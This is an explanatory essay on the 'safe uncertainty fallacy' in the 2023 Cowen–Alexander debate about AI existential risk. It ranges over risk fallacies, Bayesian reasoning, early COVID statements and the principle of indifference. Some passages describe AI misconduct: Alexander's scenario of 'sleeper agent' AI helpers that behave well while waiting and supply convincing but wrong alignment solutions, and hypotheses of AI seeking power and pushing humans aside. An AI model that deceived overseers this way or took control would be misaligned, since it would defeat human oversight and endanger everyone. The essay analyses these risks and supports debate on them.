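# The safe uncertainty fallacy: does uncertainty about existential risk justify going ahead or holding back?

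## The 2023 exchange between Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander

The safe uncertainty fallacy is the mistake of concluding that something will be safe because nobody can predict how it will turn out. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, coined the name in March 2023 in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. "MR" is Marginal Revolution, the blog of Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Cowen had just published a post there, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, arguing that no one can foresee the long-run results of artificial intelligence and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander thought this was a bad argument, and at the time he put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about one in three.

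The disagreement was about AI, but people use the same reasoning about other unfamiliar things. A patient whose doctors cannot identify a lump may decide that it is probably nothing. She has a reason to think so if she knows that most such lumps are harmless, but not if she knows only that her doctors are puzzled.

### Basic concepts

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second category includes futures in which people survive, such as under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Bankruptcy is a small-scale counterpart, because a bankrupt shopkeeper has no next year in which to make up for a bad one.

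A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain is about 70% likely has a credence of about 0.7 in rain. Her neighbour, who has looked at the radar, may reasonably have a different one. When people in the AI debate give a probability of catastrophe, often written "p(doom)", they are stating credences, not measured frequencies.

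The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £500 prize has an expected value of 0.001 × £500 + 0.999 × £0, or 50 pence, so a buyer who pays £1 for it loses 50 pence on average.

That sum is easy because the buyer knows how many tickets are in the drum. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases like this, where people can calculate the odds or estimate them from a long record, and "uncertainty" for cases where they can do neither. In Knight's sense, an insurer who covers ten thousand ordinary houses against fire faces risk, while a couple who open the first restaurant of its kind in their town face uncertainty. Deep uncertainty is a later and broader term for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities,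 the causal model or even the list of possible outcomes. Cowen puts the long-run effects of AI firmly in that category. Alexander does not deny the difficulty but thinks that a person still has to settle on a best guess.

Stakes are asymmetric when being wrong in one direction does far more harm, or is far harder to undo, than being wrong in the other. A cook who does not know whether a guest is allergic to peanuts leaves them out, even if he thinks an allergy unlikely, because they might kill the guest. The choice is easy because leaving them out only makes the sauce a little duller. Cowen disputes, among other things, that holding back on AI would sacrifice so little.

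### Cowen's argument

Cowen begins by claiming that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", because American hegemony has kept them physically safe and they have not lived through truly radical technological change. He thinks AI is about to bring such change, and that the safety provided by American hegemony is under strain. His argument then has four steps.

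1. No one at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come, and no one foresaw the final effects of fire. People can predict the short run of a radical technology, imperfectly, but not the medium or long run. Humanity still did well to go ahead.
2. The same holds for AI. The correct response to a forecast of catastrophe is therefore "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely. Extinction is one distant possibility among many others just as distant.
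3. The old stasis is ending whatever anyone decides about AI, so nobody has the option of staying put. What remains open is whether people "get something for our trouble".
4. "So we should take the plunge."

In the first step, Cowen judges the results of printing as well as people's ability to foresee them. He says printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, and he counts the writings of Lenin and Hitler and the Wars of Religion among its harms. He thinks anyone replaying history would still take it "in a heartbeat". He makes that judgement in hindsight, but he also expects that with AI the good "will considerably outweigh the bad", which is the kind of long-run forecast that he says in the second step nobody can make. Within days, Justin Weinberg noticed a related oddity in *Thinking about Life with AI*, on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. He remarked that to say AI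 will overturn most people's lives and will prove as unpredictable as fire is "itself a bold prediction". Cowen is agnostic about the particular ways in which things might go, but he is quite confident that the change will be large and good overall.

The second step also includes a psychological argument, separate from the historical one. Cowen says that destroying is easier than creating, so a story of destruction ("boom!") is easier to tell than a story of how a complicated society holds together through a great change. He therefore expects people who keep reasoning about the future from a blank slate to drift towards pessimism, and to mistake their ease in telling such stories for an ability to predict. He appeals here to Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper, who both doubted that anyone could predict or plan the course of a whole society. If he is right about the drift, a listener should give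 less weight to what pessimists conclude after long argument. He does not say how much less, and the post's only evidence for the drift is his own observation of people who have argued themselves into worry.

In the third step, Cowen raises the objection that no one would board a plane while radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that no one gets to stay on the ground. He argues that going ahead could make intelligence more freely available, help with other existential risks, and let the United States, which leads the field, extend its hegemony a little longer. Waiting, he says, might mean a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He sees no prospect of an international agreement, because governments cannot revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He also asks what kind of civilization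 turns away from more intelligence, and whether a society with so little confidence might perish with or without AI.

### Alexander's definition and his three guesses

Alexander describes the fallacy as starting from the premise that a situation is completely uncertain, so nobody can tell how it will turn out, and concluding, "Therefore, it'll be fine." He adds that this step isn't supposed to make sense, which is why it is a fallacy. He had seen it before in arguments about when advanced AI would arrive, where people who had no idea of the date concluded that it was far off. Progress then came faster than most of them expected.

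He says that he would normally go on to reconstruct the strongest version of his opponent's case, but that he has trouble finding one. He offers three guesses at what Cowen might mean:

- Things that kill all of humanity have a very low base rate, and uncertainty leaves no argument strong enough to move anyone off it.
- There are perhaps a hundred possible outcomes and extinction is only one of them, so its probability is about 1%.
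- A scenario that nobody can prove has a probability of zero.

Alexander rejects all three. The second is the closest to Cowen's words, since Cowen says that AI risk is on a par with other distant possibilities and that this shouldn't impress anyone. The first fits his examples of fire and printing. The third fits worst, because Cowen never says that the risk is zero.

Alexander's sharpest complaint is about Cowen's phrase "distant possibility". He asks whether it means 33%, 5 to 10%, or 1%. He suspects that it means no number, and that it lets Cowen avoid the charge of dismissing the risk while still telling readers not to worry. Alexander says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it 50%, and that anyone who gives another figure should make a specific case for it. The 50% rule is open to dispute, but the complaint does not depend on it, because Cowen's post contains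 no figure and the second step of its argument works only if the risk is small.

### The passages Alexander omitted

Alexander quotes Cowen at length but omits two passages. The first is a paragraph between Cowen's discussion of fire and his distress at people who argue themselves into worry. In it, Cowen introduces the term "radical agnosticism" and says that he supports constructive work on alignment, as with any other technology, and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. The second omission is longer and falls between the passage on distant possibilities and "So we should take the plunge". Here Alexander leaves out everything Cowen wrote about the plane, the end of stasis, the benefits of AI and the rivalry with China.

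The longer gap in Alexander's quotations changes the argument. In the Marginal Revolution post, the word "So" follows several paragraphs about the alternatives to going ahead, but in Alexander's quotations it follows a passage about unpredictability. Cowen therefore seems to go directly from "no one can foresee those futures" to the conclusion that we should go ahead. When the online magazine The Free Press reprinted the essay in May 2023 as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the editor read it differently, summarizing Cowen's case in the introduction as the claim that nobody can or will stop this technology, not as an inference from ignorance to safety.

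Cowen and Alexander were arguing about how likely AI is to end in extinction, given how little anyone can foresee, and about what to do, given that likelihood and the available alternatives. Alexander's criticism applies to Cowen's answer to the first question, since Cowen does treat the risk as distant because the future is unforeseeable. It does not apply to the claim that stasis is over, which could be true or false whatever the odds of catastrophe.

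Even with the missing passages restored, Cowen's argument is open to objection, because his policy depends on his estimate of the risk. A reader who shared Alexander's 33% could grant that stasis is ending and still think the risk far too high to accept for "something for our trouble", unless going slower would leave the danger just as great. Leopold Aschenbrenner addressed the question of what to do more directly in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, on the blog For Our Posterity. He accepted Cowen's call for historical reasoning, and concluded from history that advanced AI will in effect be the most powerful weapon ever made. He rejected both "shut it all down" and "just go for it", and proposed instead a crash programme of alignment research, modelled on the American drive for COVID vaccines, together with self-regulation by the AI laboratories and independent monitoring.

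### Mowshowitz's line-by-line reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and its risks, answered Cowen's whole post passage by passage, including the parts that Alexander left out. He agrees with Cowen about nearly every past technology and about systems like GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. He disagrees about AI that exceeds human intelligence, because he expects most outcomes beyond that point to be bad. He does not regard this as a "specific scenario", because much more capable things tend to take control from less capable ones, and one can reject most of the details of any particular story and still expect that. In the plane analogy, he says that he would refuse to board even if he were 90% confident in the landing, and that if everyone must fly some day, people should work on airplane safety. He grants that permanent stasis is impossible, and he doubts that China would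 get far on its own. He gives an example, using numbers he does not endorse, in which an American AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a Chinese one has a 75% chance. Building the American one first might then be the right choice, made "with heavy hearts", but it would still carry a 50% chance of killing everyone.

That last point separates belief from action more clearly than anything else in the exchange. An argument about China can justify taking a risk, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is.

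### Cowen's later demands for evidence

Cowen returned to the subject in April in a Marginal Revolution post titled *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023). He had asked GPT-4 for a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with a formal model or calibration, showing that the risk was fairly high. He read its answer as "nothing, there is no such paper", and said he had never seen Alexander or Mowshowitz point to one either. He argued that if the chance of catastrophe were 99%, or even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics. He added that the absence of such a paper does not make the claims wrong, so his position differs somewhat from Alexander's third guess.

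In reply, Richard Ngo, then on the governance team at OpenAI, agreed that alignment researchers had been remiss about formal papers and said he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper making the case. He doubted that a formal model would clarify much. His own aim was to establish a credible scientific hypothesis that AI systems might seek power against human wishes. He thought most people who found the hypothesis credible would agree that it deserved investigation, whether their credence was nearer 10% or 90%.

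Cowen's request is hard to reconcile with his March post. If no one can foresee these futures, neither can a referee at *Nature*, and a published model shouldn't change a radical agnostic's mind. Yet Cowen wrote that such a paper would make the idea more credible to him. He seems less agnostic than he first sounded. He seems to think that the arguments so far are of the wrong kind, and that a better kind could change his mind.

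Cowen was still pressing the point three years later. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) reports that Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias replies that the worriers' investment advice has mostly been bullish, and that he profited well from the advice he took. The worriers expect AI to transform the economy, with some chance that the transformation kills everyone. The transformation matters most for investment decisions, so a worrier and an enthusiast will buy much the same shares.

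### Alexander's own estimates

Alexander had explained his 33% about two weeks before the exchange, in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, on Astral Codex Ten (2023). Published estimates at the time ranged from 2%, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to above 90%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the extreme pessimists. Alexander gave his own estimate as "probably around 33%" and admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify.

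Alexander expects that before any AI can kill everyone unaided, there will be many weaker ones, some as able as the greatest human scientists and cooperative enough to do useful work. People could set millions of these to work on alignment. He thinks this help will probably arrive in time, which is why he puts the chance of survival at two in three. The pessimistic version differs only in that some of the helpers are "sleeper agents", systems that behave well while they wait for a chance to pursue other goals, and whose solutions to the alignment problem would be convincing but wrong. Alexander therefore meets his own demand that a figure other than 50% should come with a specific case, although his case explains only why his estimate of the risk is below 50%, not why it is 33% rather than 20% or 40%.

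In June 2026, Alexander set out his views again in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, and his p(doom) had come down to 20%. More exactly, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass the "point of no return" will want to eliminate humanity. After that point, people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to do so. The figure assumes companies' current safety efforts; if they did only what normal corporate incentives encourage, he would say 50%.

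If those AIs do not eliminate humanity, Alexander sees a further 30% chance that human potential will be permanently curtailed, whether through partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a war or engineered plague along the way. Extinction and permanent curtailment are both existential catastrophes under the usual definition. He words the 30% as conditional on survival, so the total risk is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44, though he does not do this sum himself.

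It is therefore hard to say whether Alexander has grown more optimistic. In the post that named the fallacy, he calls his 33% a chance of "existential risk" in one place and of "human extinction" in another. His estimate has fallen if the 33% referred to extinction, which he now puts at 20%, but it has risen if the 33% referred to existential risk, which he now puts at 44%.

He also admits that the 20% is a rough estimate. He sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return, and notes that this might seem to justify lowering his estimate to about 12%. He doesn't do so, partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already going well, and partly because a pause mostly postpones the danger. He thinks his true figure is a few points above or below 20%, depending on how one treats the pause, and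 rounds both versions to 20%. He concedes that he may be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

Alexander argued the case again on 6 October 2026 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, this time against Pinker, a psychologist. He says that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to think progress will stop at any particular point, including just short of human ability. The second claim is a kind of appeal to ignorance, since it relies on nobody knowing where progress will stop. Without the record of past improvement, that ignorance would give no reason to expect the next model to be better.

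## The faulty step, its sound relatives and its mirror image

Written out in full, the safe uncertainty fallacy has one premise and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can predict how X will turn out.
2. Therefore X will turn out fine.

The premise that the outcome is unpredictable may well be true, but it doesn't favour one outcome over another. The argument would be just as good if it concluded that things will go badly instead of fine. To conclude that they will go fine, it needs a second premise linking unpredictability to safety, which people who reason this way rarely supply.

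People who think uncertainty justifies going ahead might say that unpredictable things generally turn out fine. That claim about the past needs examples to support it, and Cowen offers fire and printing. If the examples are good, they are what support the conclusion, and the uncertainty means only that nobody has better evidence. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives an example where such reasoning is sound. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he suspects that it doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer. He is relying on what he knows about things in general, and his ignorance about this drug adds no further support.

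Or they might say that if X were dangerous, somebody would have shown it by now. A mechanic who has taken the brakes apart can reason like this, because worn pads are easy to see. But this premise conflicts with the original one, that nobody can predict anything about X. If that were true, nobody could have predicted the danger either, so we would expect nobody to have shown it whether or not it is real.

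### Errors that resemble it

The argument from ignorance is the inference that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Alexander's third guess about Cowen, that an unproven scenario has a probability of zero, is an example. This argument is closely related to the safe uncertainty fallacy. The difference is that someone who says "nobody has proved that this is dangerous" has to back down when given a proof, while someone who says "nobody can foresee such things" can give the same answer to every forecast of harm, however good.

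"There is no evidence of harm" can mean that people have looked hard and found nothing, or that nobody has looked. A listener usually can't tell which from the phrase alone.

In *Fallacies of risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson named ten errors that he thought were common in public debates about risk. Three of them resemble the one Alexander described.

| Argument | Premise | Conclusion |
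|---|---|---|
| Safe uncertainty fallacy | Nobody can predict how X will turn out. | X will turn out fine. |
| Argument from ignorance | Nobody has proved that X is dangerous. | X is not dangerous. |
| Ostrich's fallacy | Nobody can detect any harm from X. | X does no harm worth worrying about. |
| Proof-seeking fallacy | There is no scientific proof that X is dangerous. | Nobody should act against X. |
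| Delay fallacy | If we wait, we will know more about X. | Nobody should decide about X now. |

An example that Hansson had used a few years earlier helps explain the ostrich's fallacy. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson 2000), a talk at a Swedish environment ministry conference, imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. Chemical A causes a liver cancer that almost nobody otherwise gets, so doctors can identify every victim. Chemical B raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. Nobody can tell which five of the fifteen patients got it from the chemical, but Hansson says the increase would be statistically detectable. (This is optimistic with only 1,000 people, since chance alone would produce fifteen or more cases about one time in twelve.) Chemical C raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, or from 100 cases to 105. Chance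 commonly moves such a count by ten in either direction, so a study of these people would probably find nothing, even though C harms as many people as A does.

Hansson then estimated how much harm can go undetected in this way. As a rough rule, he said, studies of human populations reliably detect an added risk only if it is at least a tenth of the risk people already run. For a disease that kills about one person in ten, a chemical could therefore kill one in every hundred people exposed without anyone noticing. The limits usually proposed for a tolerable risk of death are between one in 100,000 and one in a million, and he had trouble finding any above one in 10,000. An undetected risk can therefore be hundreds or thousands of times larger than people would knowingly accept, which is why he called the step from "no known risk" to "no risk" dangerous.

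The proof-seeking and delay fallacies are different because they end in a policy, so a minister who commits one may privately think that X is quite dangerous. Curry (2013), a post by the climate scientist Judith Curry, reprints Hansson's explanation of both. He thinks scientists are right to demand strong evidence before accepting that an effect exists, since in science a false positive usually does more damage than a false negative. When the question is whether to go on exposing people to a possible poison, missing a real danger is often the worse mistake, and the standard of proof should change to match. As for delay, he points out that "we will know more if we wait" is true at every stage of every decision, so people can always use it to put off reducing a risk, while the problem may be getting worse. There are sometimes good reasons to wait, but people who want to wait need to say what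 they expect to learn and what harm the delay will do.

Curry reprinted the list because she saw most of it in arguments about climate change. Some climate sceptics also make the inference that Alexander objects to, arguing that climate models are too unreliable to predict warming and concluding that warming is nothing to worry about. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. If the models behind that range are poor, that is a reason to widen it, and a wider range includes 6 °C as well as 1 °C. A critic needs a further reason to think that the models err on the high side. One commenter on Curry's post expected the changes to be unpredictable and recommended alertness, "imaginative preparation" and cheap energy. That may be good advice if the changes are small, but their unpredictability is no reason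 to think they will be.

### When finding nothing is evidence of safety

Sometimes a lack of evidence really does show that something is safe, or at least makes it more likely. What matters is how probable it was that people would have found the hazard if it had been there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

P(hazard, given that the search found nothing) = P(hazard) × P(search finds nothing, given a hazard) ÷ P(search finds nothing)

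Suppose a toxicologist has 1,000 new substances and 300 of them are hazardous, so her credence that any given one is hazardous starts at 30%. Her test catches 80% of hazardous substances and never raises a false alarm. It catches 240 of the 300 hazardous substances and misses 60, which pass along with the 700 harmless ones. Of the 760 substances that pass, then, 60 are hazardous. When the test finds nothing, her credence that the substance is hazardous should fall from 30% to about 8%, though she still can't be sure that it's harmless.

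Suppose instead that her test catches only 5% of hazardous substances. It catches 15 and misses 285, and 985 substances pass. If a substance passes, her credence that it is hazardous should be 285/985, or about 29%, almost the same as the 30% she started with. With either test, she can truthfully say that she tested the substance and found no evidence of harm. If she had never tested it, she could still say that there was no evidence of harm, and her credence would be 30%.

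Hansson's chemical C is an example of the weak test. The result also depends on the toxicologist's starting probability. If she had started at 70%, because the substance closely resembled known poisons, even the good test would have lowered her probability only to about 32%.

### The coronavirus in January 2020

Alexander's own example of the "no evidence" mistake is from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In his telling, people worried that the new coronavirus might spread from person to person, and doctors searched the literature, found that nobody had studied the matter, and told everyone to relax. He doesn't name any of these doctors. Public health officials did make similar-sounding statements, but they had done more than read the literature, and several were openly unsure.

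The World Health Organization (WHO) published its first notice about the outbreak on 5 January. A thread on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, *When did the WHO decide there was evidence of human-to-human transmission*, preserves the wording. Relying on the Chinese investigators, WHO wrote that there was "no evidence of significant human-to-human transmission". Five days later it wrote that preliminary investigation "suggests that there is no significant human-to-human transmission". Although hedged, the second statement is a stronger claim, because it goes from reporting no evidence of significant transmission to suggesting that there was none.

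WHO's *COVID-19* (2020), a notice dated 12 January, gives the clearest account of the search behind these statements. By then there were 41 confirmed cases, and Chinese authorities had followed up 763 of the patients' close contacts, including healthcare workers, without finding any further infections. This is the right kind of test, because a virus that passes between people should turn up in patients' contacts. If the investigators were good at recognizing new cases, finding none among 763 contacts would be strong evidence against spread between people.

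The investigators were probably not good at detecting transmission. In an interview in Caixin Global's *Why Thousands of Covid-19 Cases May Have Been Missed in Wuhan* (2020), a doctor at a Hubei provincial hospital could not understand why the city's health commission required a link to the Huanan seafood market for diagnosis. Under that rule, a man who caught the virus from his wife and had never been near the market would not have counted as a case. If investigators applied the rule to the 763 contacts, they could have followed them for months without recording a single transmission. China's first national case definition, issued in mid-January, was also narrow. According to the modelling study *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, the share of infections that officials detected rose about sevenfold when the second version replaced the first, and it rose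 again with later revisions. Multiplying the study's central estimates together suggests that the first version would have detected only about one infection for every 80 that the fifth would have.

There was also good reason to expect transmission before anyone looked. On 14 January Maria Van Kerkhove, WHO's technical lead for the outbreak, told reporters that limited transmission was "certainly possible" (footage in UN Geneva's *New Coronavirus China*, 2020). In an early timeline of its response, WHO noted that she said this would not be surprising given experience with SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases. Finding nothing should reassure people least when the starting credence is high and the search is weak. For example, if the starting credence is 70% and the search would catch transmission 5% of the time, the credence after finding nothing is still about 69%.

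On the same day, WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had so far found "no clear evidence" of the virus passing between people, a statement WHO's critics have quoted ever since. According to a *Guardian* report relayed by Business Insider, unease within WHO about Van Kerkhove's warnings had prompted the tweet. The tweet accurately described what the investigators had found, but someone who saw only the tweet would not have known how little that meant. The Wuhan health commission was more careful. It conceded that some patients had never visited the market and that limited transmission remained possible, as the Chinese news site Sixth Tone reported in *Human Transmission of Wuhan Pneumonia 'Cannot Be Ruled Out'*.

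Evidence of human-to-human transmission came within days. According to WHO's later chronology (2020), its Western Pacific office reported evidence of limited transmission on 19 January, and by 21 January said it was "now very clear" that there was at least some. Chinese authorities acknowledged such transmission on 20 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. By 23 January, the question was how fast the virus was spreading. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) gave a preliminary estimate that each infected person would infect between 1.4 and 2.5 others.

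Alexander is therefore right about the mistake, but the official statements are a less simple example of it than his story suggests. WHO also treated human-to-human transmission as an open question. Before 12 January it had advised health workers to take droplet and contact precautions when caring for patients, which would have made little sense if it had been confident that patients could not infect them. But it advised against any restrictions on travel or trade with China "based on the information currently available". Whether that advice was wise depends on how likely transmission was and on how much good and harm restrictions would have done.

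### From "we cannot rule it out" to "it must be stopped"

Curry remarked that each of Hansson's fallacies has a converse, and this one does too. Some people make the same error in the opposite direction and go from "we cannot rule out a catastrophe" to "a catastrophe is likely". The premise means only that the probability is above zero, so it could be one in a billion or nine in ten.

Bayes' rule applies here as well. Suppose again that the probability of a hazard is 30%, and that nobody has managed to prove the technology safe. If researchers could prove a harmless technology safe 80% of the time, their failure raises the probability of a hazard to about 68%. If they could do so only 10% of the time, because such proofs are very hard to find, their failure raises it to about 32%. Nobody knows how to prove that a future technology will never cause a disaster, so the lack of a proof for AI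 is very weak evidence that AI in particular is dangerous.

Others skip the question of likelihood and conclude that "it must be stopped". This is a decision, so a rule about decisions could support it. *Neither acceptable nor certain* (2009), an article critical of precautionary regulation, describes one such rule, under which governments should prohibit an activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it carries no appreciable risk. Someone who adopts this rule avoids the logical error but has to defend the rule. One difficulty is that prohibitions can also do harm. A ban on a new vaccine might let a disease spread, and nobody can show in advance that it won't, so the rule, applied consistently, would forbid both the vaccine and the ban.

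In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2025) makes the best-known complaint against this way of arguing, that it would work against almost anything new. It reminds him of the science fiction writer Gregory Benford's line, "Never do anything for the first time." Smith accepts that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. But he thinks people could also tell a story of unforeseen catastrophe about synthetic biology, social media or video games. Video games, for example, might entrance us so much that we stop having children. He adds that universal literacy and low child mortality may already have doomed humanity to dwindle away. He says we would still be hunter-gatherers if our ancestors had been this afraid of agriculture.

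I think this works as an objection to "we cannot rule it out, so it must be stopped", except in one respect.

 

However, the items on Smith's list are not equally speculative. He also mentions nuclear weapons, which governments guard far more closely than video games because everyone knows how nuclear weapons would kill people.

The best reply to Smith builds on that difference. People who worry about AI usually offer more than the bare possibility of disaster. Smith reads *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as arguing that nobody should build superintelligent AI because it might kill us. The title makes a much stronger claim, and Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for it. They argue that developers can't choose the goals that AI systems end up with after training, and that a system with its own goals and far more capability than people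 would have the means and a motive to push us aside. Either claim could be false, but neither has a counterpart in the case of video games or literacy.

A reader can test any such argument by crossing out everything specific to AI. If the conclusion still follows from "it is new, it is powerful and nobody knows what it will do", the argument would also have ruled out agriculture, and Smith's complaint is fair. If the conclusion no longer follows, the argument depends on its claims about AI, and a critic has to show what is wrong with them. The same test applies to reassurance. Someone who says that AI will be fine because engineers will notice and fix dangerous behaviour in weaker systems first has made a claim about AI that others can check, unlike someone who says that it will be fine because nobody can see the future.

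### What uncertainty does to confidence

An optimist might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and a pessimist at 95%, each relying on a long chain of reasoning about how AI will develop. If both learn that people are bad at this kind of reasoning, they have a reason to become less confident, so the pessimist's estimate should fall and the optimist's should rise. Cowen's agnosticism is therefore a real objection to someone like Yudkowsky, whose estimate is above 90%. It counts equally against Cowen's own optimism, but has much less force against Alexander's 33%, which is already the estimate of someone who doesn't know what will happen.

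Someone who stops trusting a forecast should go back to whatever she had reason to believe without it, and she can still be confident if that belief has other support. Suppose a traveller hears an astrologer predict that her flight will crash, then reflects that astrologers can't foresee anything. She shouldn't settle on a middling probability of a crash. She should go back to her earlier belief that airliners very rarely crash, because the record of millions of flights provides a well-measured and very small probability. Cowen and Alexander disagree about whether there is any such probability to go back to for AI that exceeds human ability.

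## What probability, if any, follows from ignorance

Suppose there is no such probability, and someone knows nothing about how advanced AI will turn out. Cowen's post still seems to give her a reason to think extinction unlikely. He argues that extinction is one of a great many possible futures, all of them distant. If this argument works, it derives a low probability from ignorance alone.

### Counting the ways a visit could end

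On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies the argument to a different case. Astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, and nobody has any idea what will happen. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium for their reactor, or convert us to their religion. They might be long dead, or they might thrive at 800°F and be on their way to colonize Venus. They might also kill everyone. Alexander adds that there are dozens of possibilities besides these seven.

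People turn a list like this into probabilities by using the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favor one over another. The result depends on how they divide the outcomes.

| Division of the outcomes | Number of outcomes | Probability that the aliens kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| They kill everyone, or they don't | 2 | 50% |
| Alexander's seven endings, plus "something else" | 8 | 12.5% |
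| A hundred endings, one of them fatal | 100 | 1% |

The astronomers know no more in the last row than in the first. The probability falls only because the list is longer, and Alexander jokes that with a little more cleverness he could get it below 0.5%, which would take just over 200 endings. A pessimist could instead list 99 ways for the aliens to kill everyone, such as poisoning the air, boiling the oceans or accidentally knocking the Earth out of its orbit, and group every harmless visit under a single hundredth ending. The probability that the aliens kill everyone is then 99%.

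Alexander objects that such lists treat their entries as equally specific and equally likely. He imagines aliens whose religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years, and asks whether this counts as one scenario in the same way as "the aliens want to study us". It obviously shouldn't. There is a good reason to count each face of a die once. As the philosopher of science John Norton explains in *Problems for Probability*, people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them with vigour, so that every face has an equal chance. No such process makes the possible outcomes of an alien visit equally likely.

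### Van Fraassen's cube factory

Always dividing the possibilities into pieces of equal size doesn't rescue the principle, as an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen shows. In the version used in *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability* (Rinard 2014), a factory makes identical cubes with sides no longer than 2 feet, and nobody knows anything else about them. How likely is it that the sides are 1 foot or less?

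- The length of a side is between 0 and 2 feet, and lengths up to 1 foot make up half of that range, so the probability is 1/2.
- The area of a face is between 0 and 4 square feet. A 1-foot side gives a face of 1 square foot, a quarter of the way along, so the probability is 1/4.
- The volume is between 0 and 8 cubic feet, and a 1-foot cube has a volume of 1 cubic foot, so the probability is 1/8. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, gives this version, with centimetres for feet.

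A cube with sides of 1 foot or less is the same cube whether one measures its sides, its faces or its volume, so these are three different probabilities for one event. Someone who accepted the first two could make trades that guarantee a loss. She would pay 50 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the sides are 1 foot or less, then sell it back for 25 pence when the buyer describes the same condition in terms of area.

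All three divisions are tidy, and scientists face real choices between divisions like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions that climate scientists use both the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls out. The two are inversely related, so they describe essentially the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ice stays up for between one and four hours. If all times in that range are equally likely, the chance that it falls within two hours is 1/3. If all fall rates are equally likely instead, the chance is 2/3. A scientist who says she has no idea about either quantity hasn't said which of these chances she believes.

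### Alexander's 50% rule

Alexander's rule that total uncertainty means 50% runs into the same problem. If we are totally uncertain about the starship, the rule gives each of the seven endings 50%, for a total of 350%. The rule seems right for his own example, "are bloxors greeblic?", because both words are nonsense and nothing favours the statement over its denial.

The rule also goes wrong for existential risk. Someone totally uncertain about AI would have to give a probability of 50% to both "AI will cause an existential catastrophe" and "AI will cause human extinction". Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so she would have to give 0% to all the other kinds. She would then be certain that AI won't lead to a permanent worldwide tyranny, even though she started out totally uncertain.

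The 50% rule works for bloxors because nobody knows what the words mean. People know what "extinction" means and that it is a fairly specific outcome, so hardly anyone is as ignorant about it as we are about bloxors. It is fair for Alexander to demand a specific case from anyone who gives another figure, but someone who says 50% about extinction should have to make one too.

### Mowshowitz and the arrangements of matter

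Mowshowitz also counts possibilities, but he reaches the opposite conclusion from Cowen. He says a true radical agnostic should consider the possible arrangements of matter, or the possible minds and their values, and notice that hardly any of them include what people care about. On this view, ignorance should make us expect a bad outcome.

Almost all the possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms contain no people, but this doesn't make extinction likely, because the arrangements aren't equally likely to come about. Each one develops out of the one before, and the main reason to expect people on Earth next year is that there are people on it now. Anyone who had counted arrangements in 1440 to predict the effects of the printing press would have expected everyone to be gone by 1441.

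Mowshowitz answers that the Earth suits people because human intelligence keeps arranging it that way, with no other intelligence working against it, and that this would change if AI took over the arranging. He may be right, but this is a claim about causes and doesn't depend on counting possibilities. An argument about AI minds also has to consider causes, because developers train an AI on human writing and then adjust it until they like how it behaves, rather than picking it at random from all possible minds. Whether it ends up with goals that people can live with depends on how well that process works, which is what alignment researchers disagree about. Mowshowitz himself objects to Cowen dividing the future into arbitrary classes and treating them all as equally distant.

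### Detailed stories and broad classes

Mowshowitz makes a better point about the phrase "specific scenario". Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, because that detail could be false. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. Cowen is therefore right that any detailed account of how AI kills everyone is unlikely. But many different stories can end the same way. If thirty stories exclude one another and each has a probability of 1%, the chance that one of them happens is 30%.

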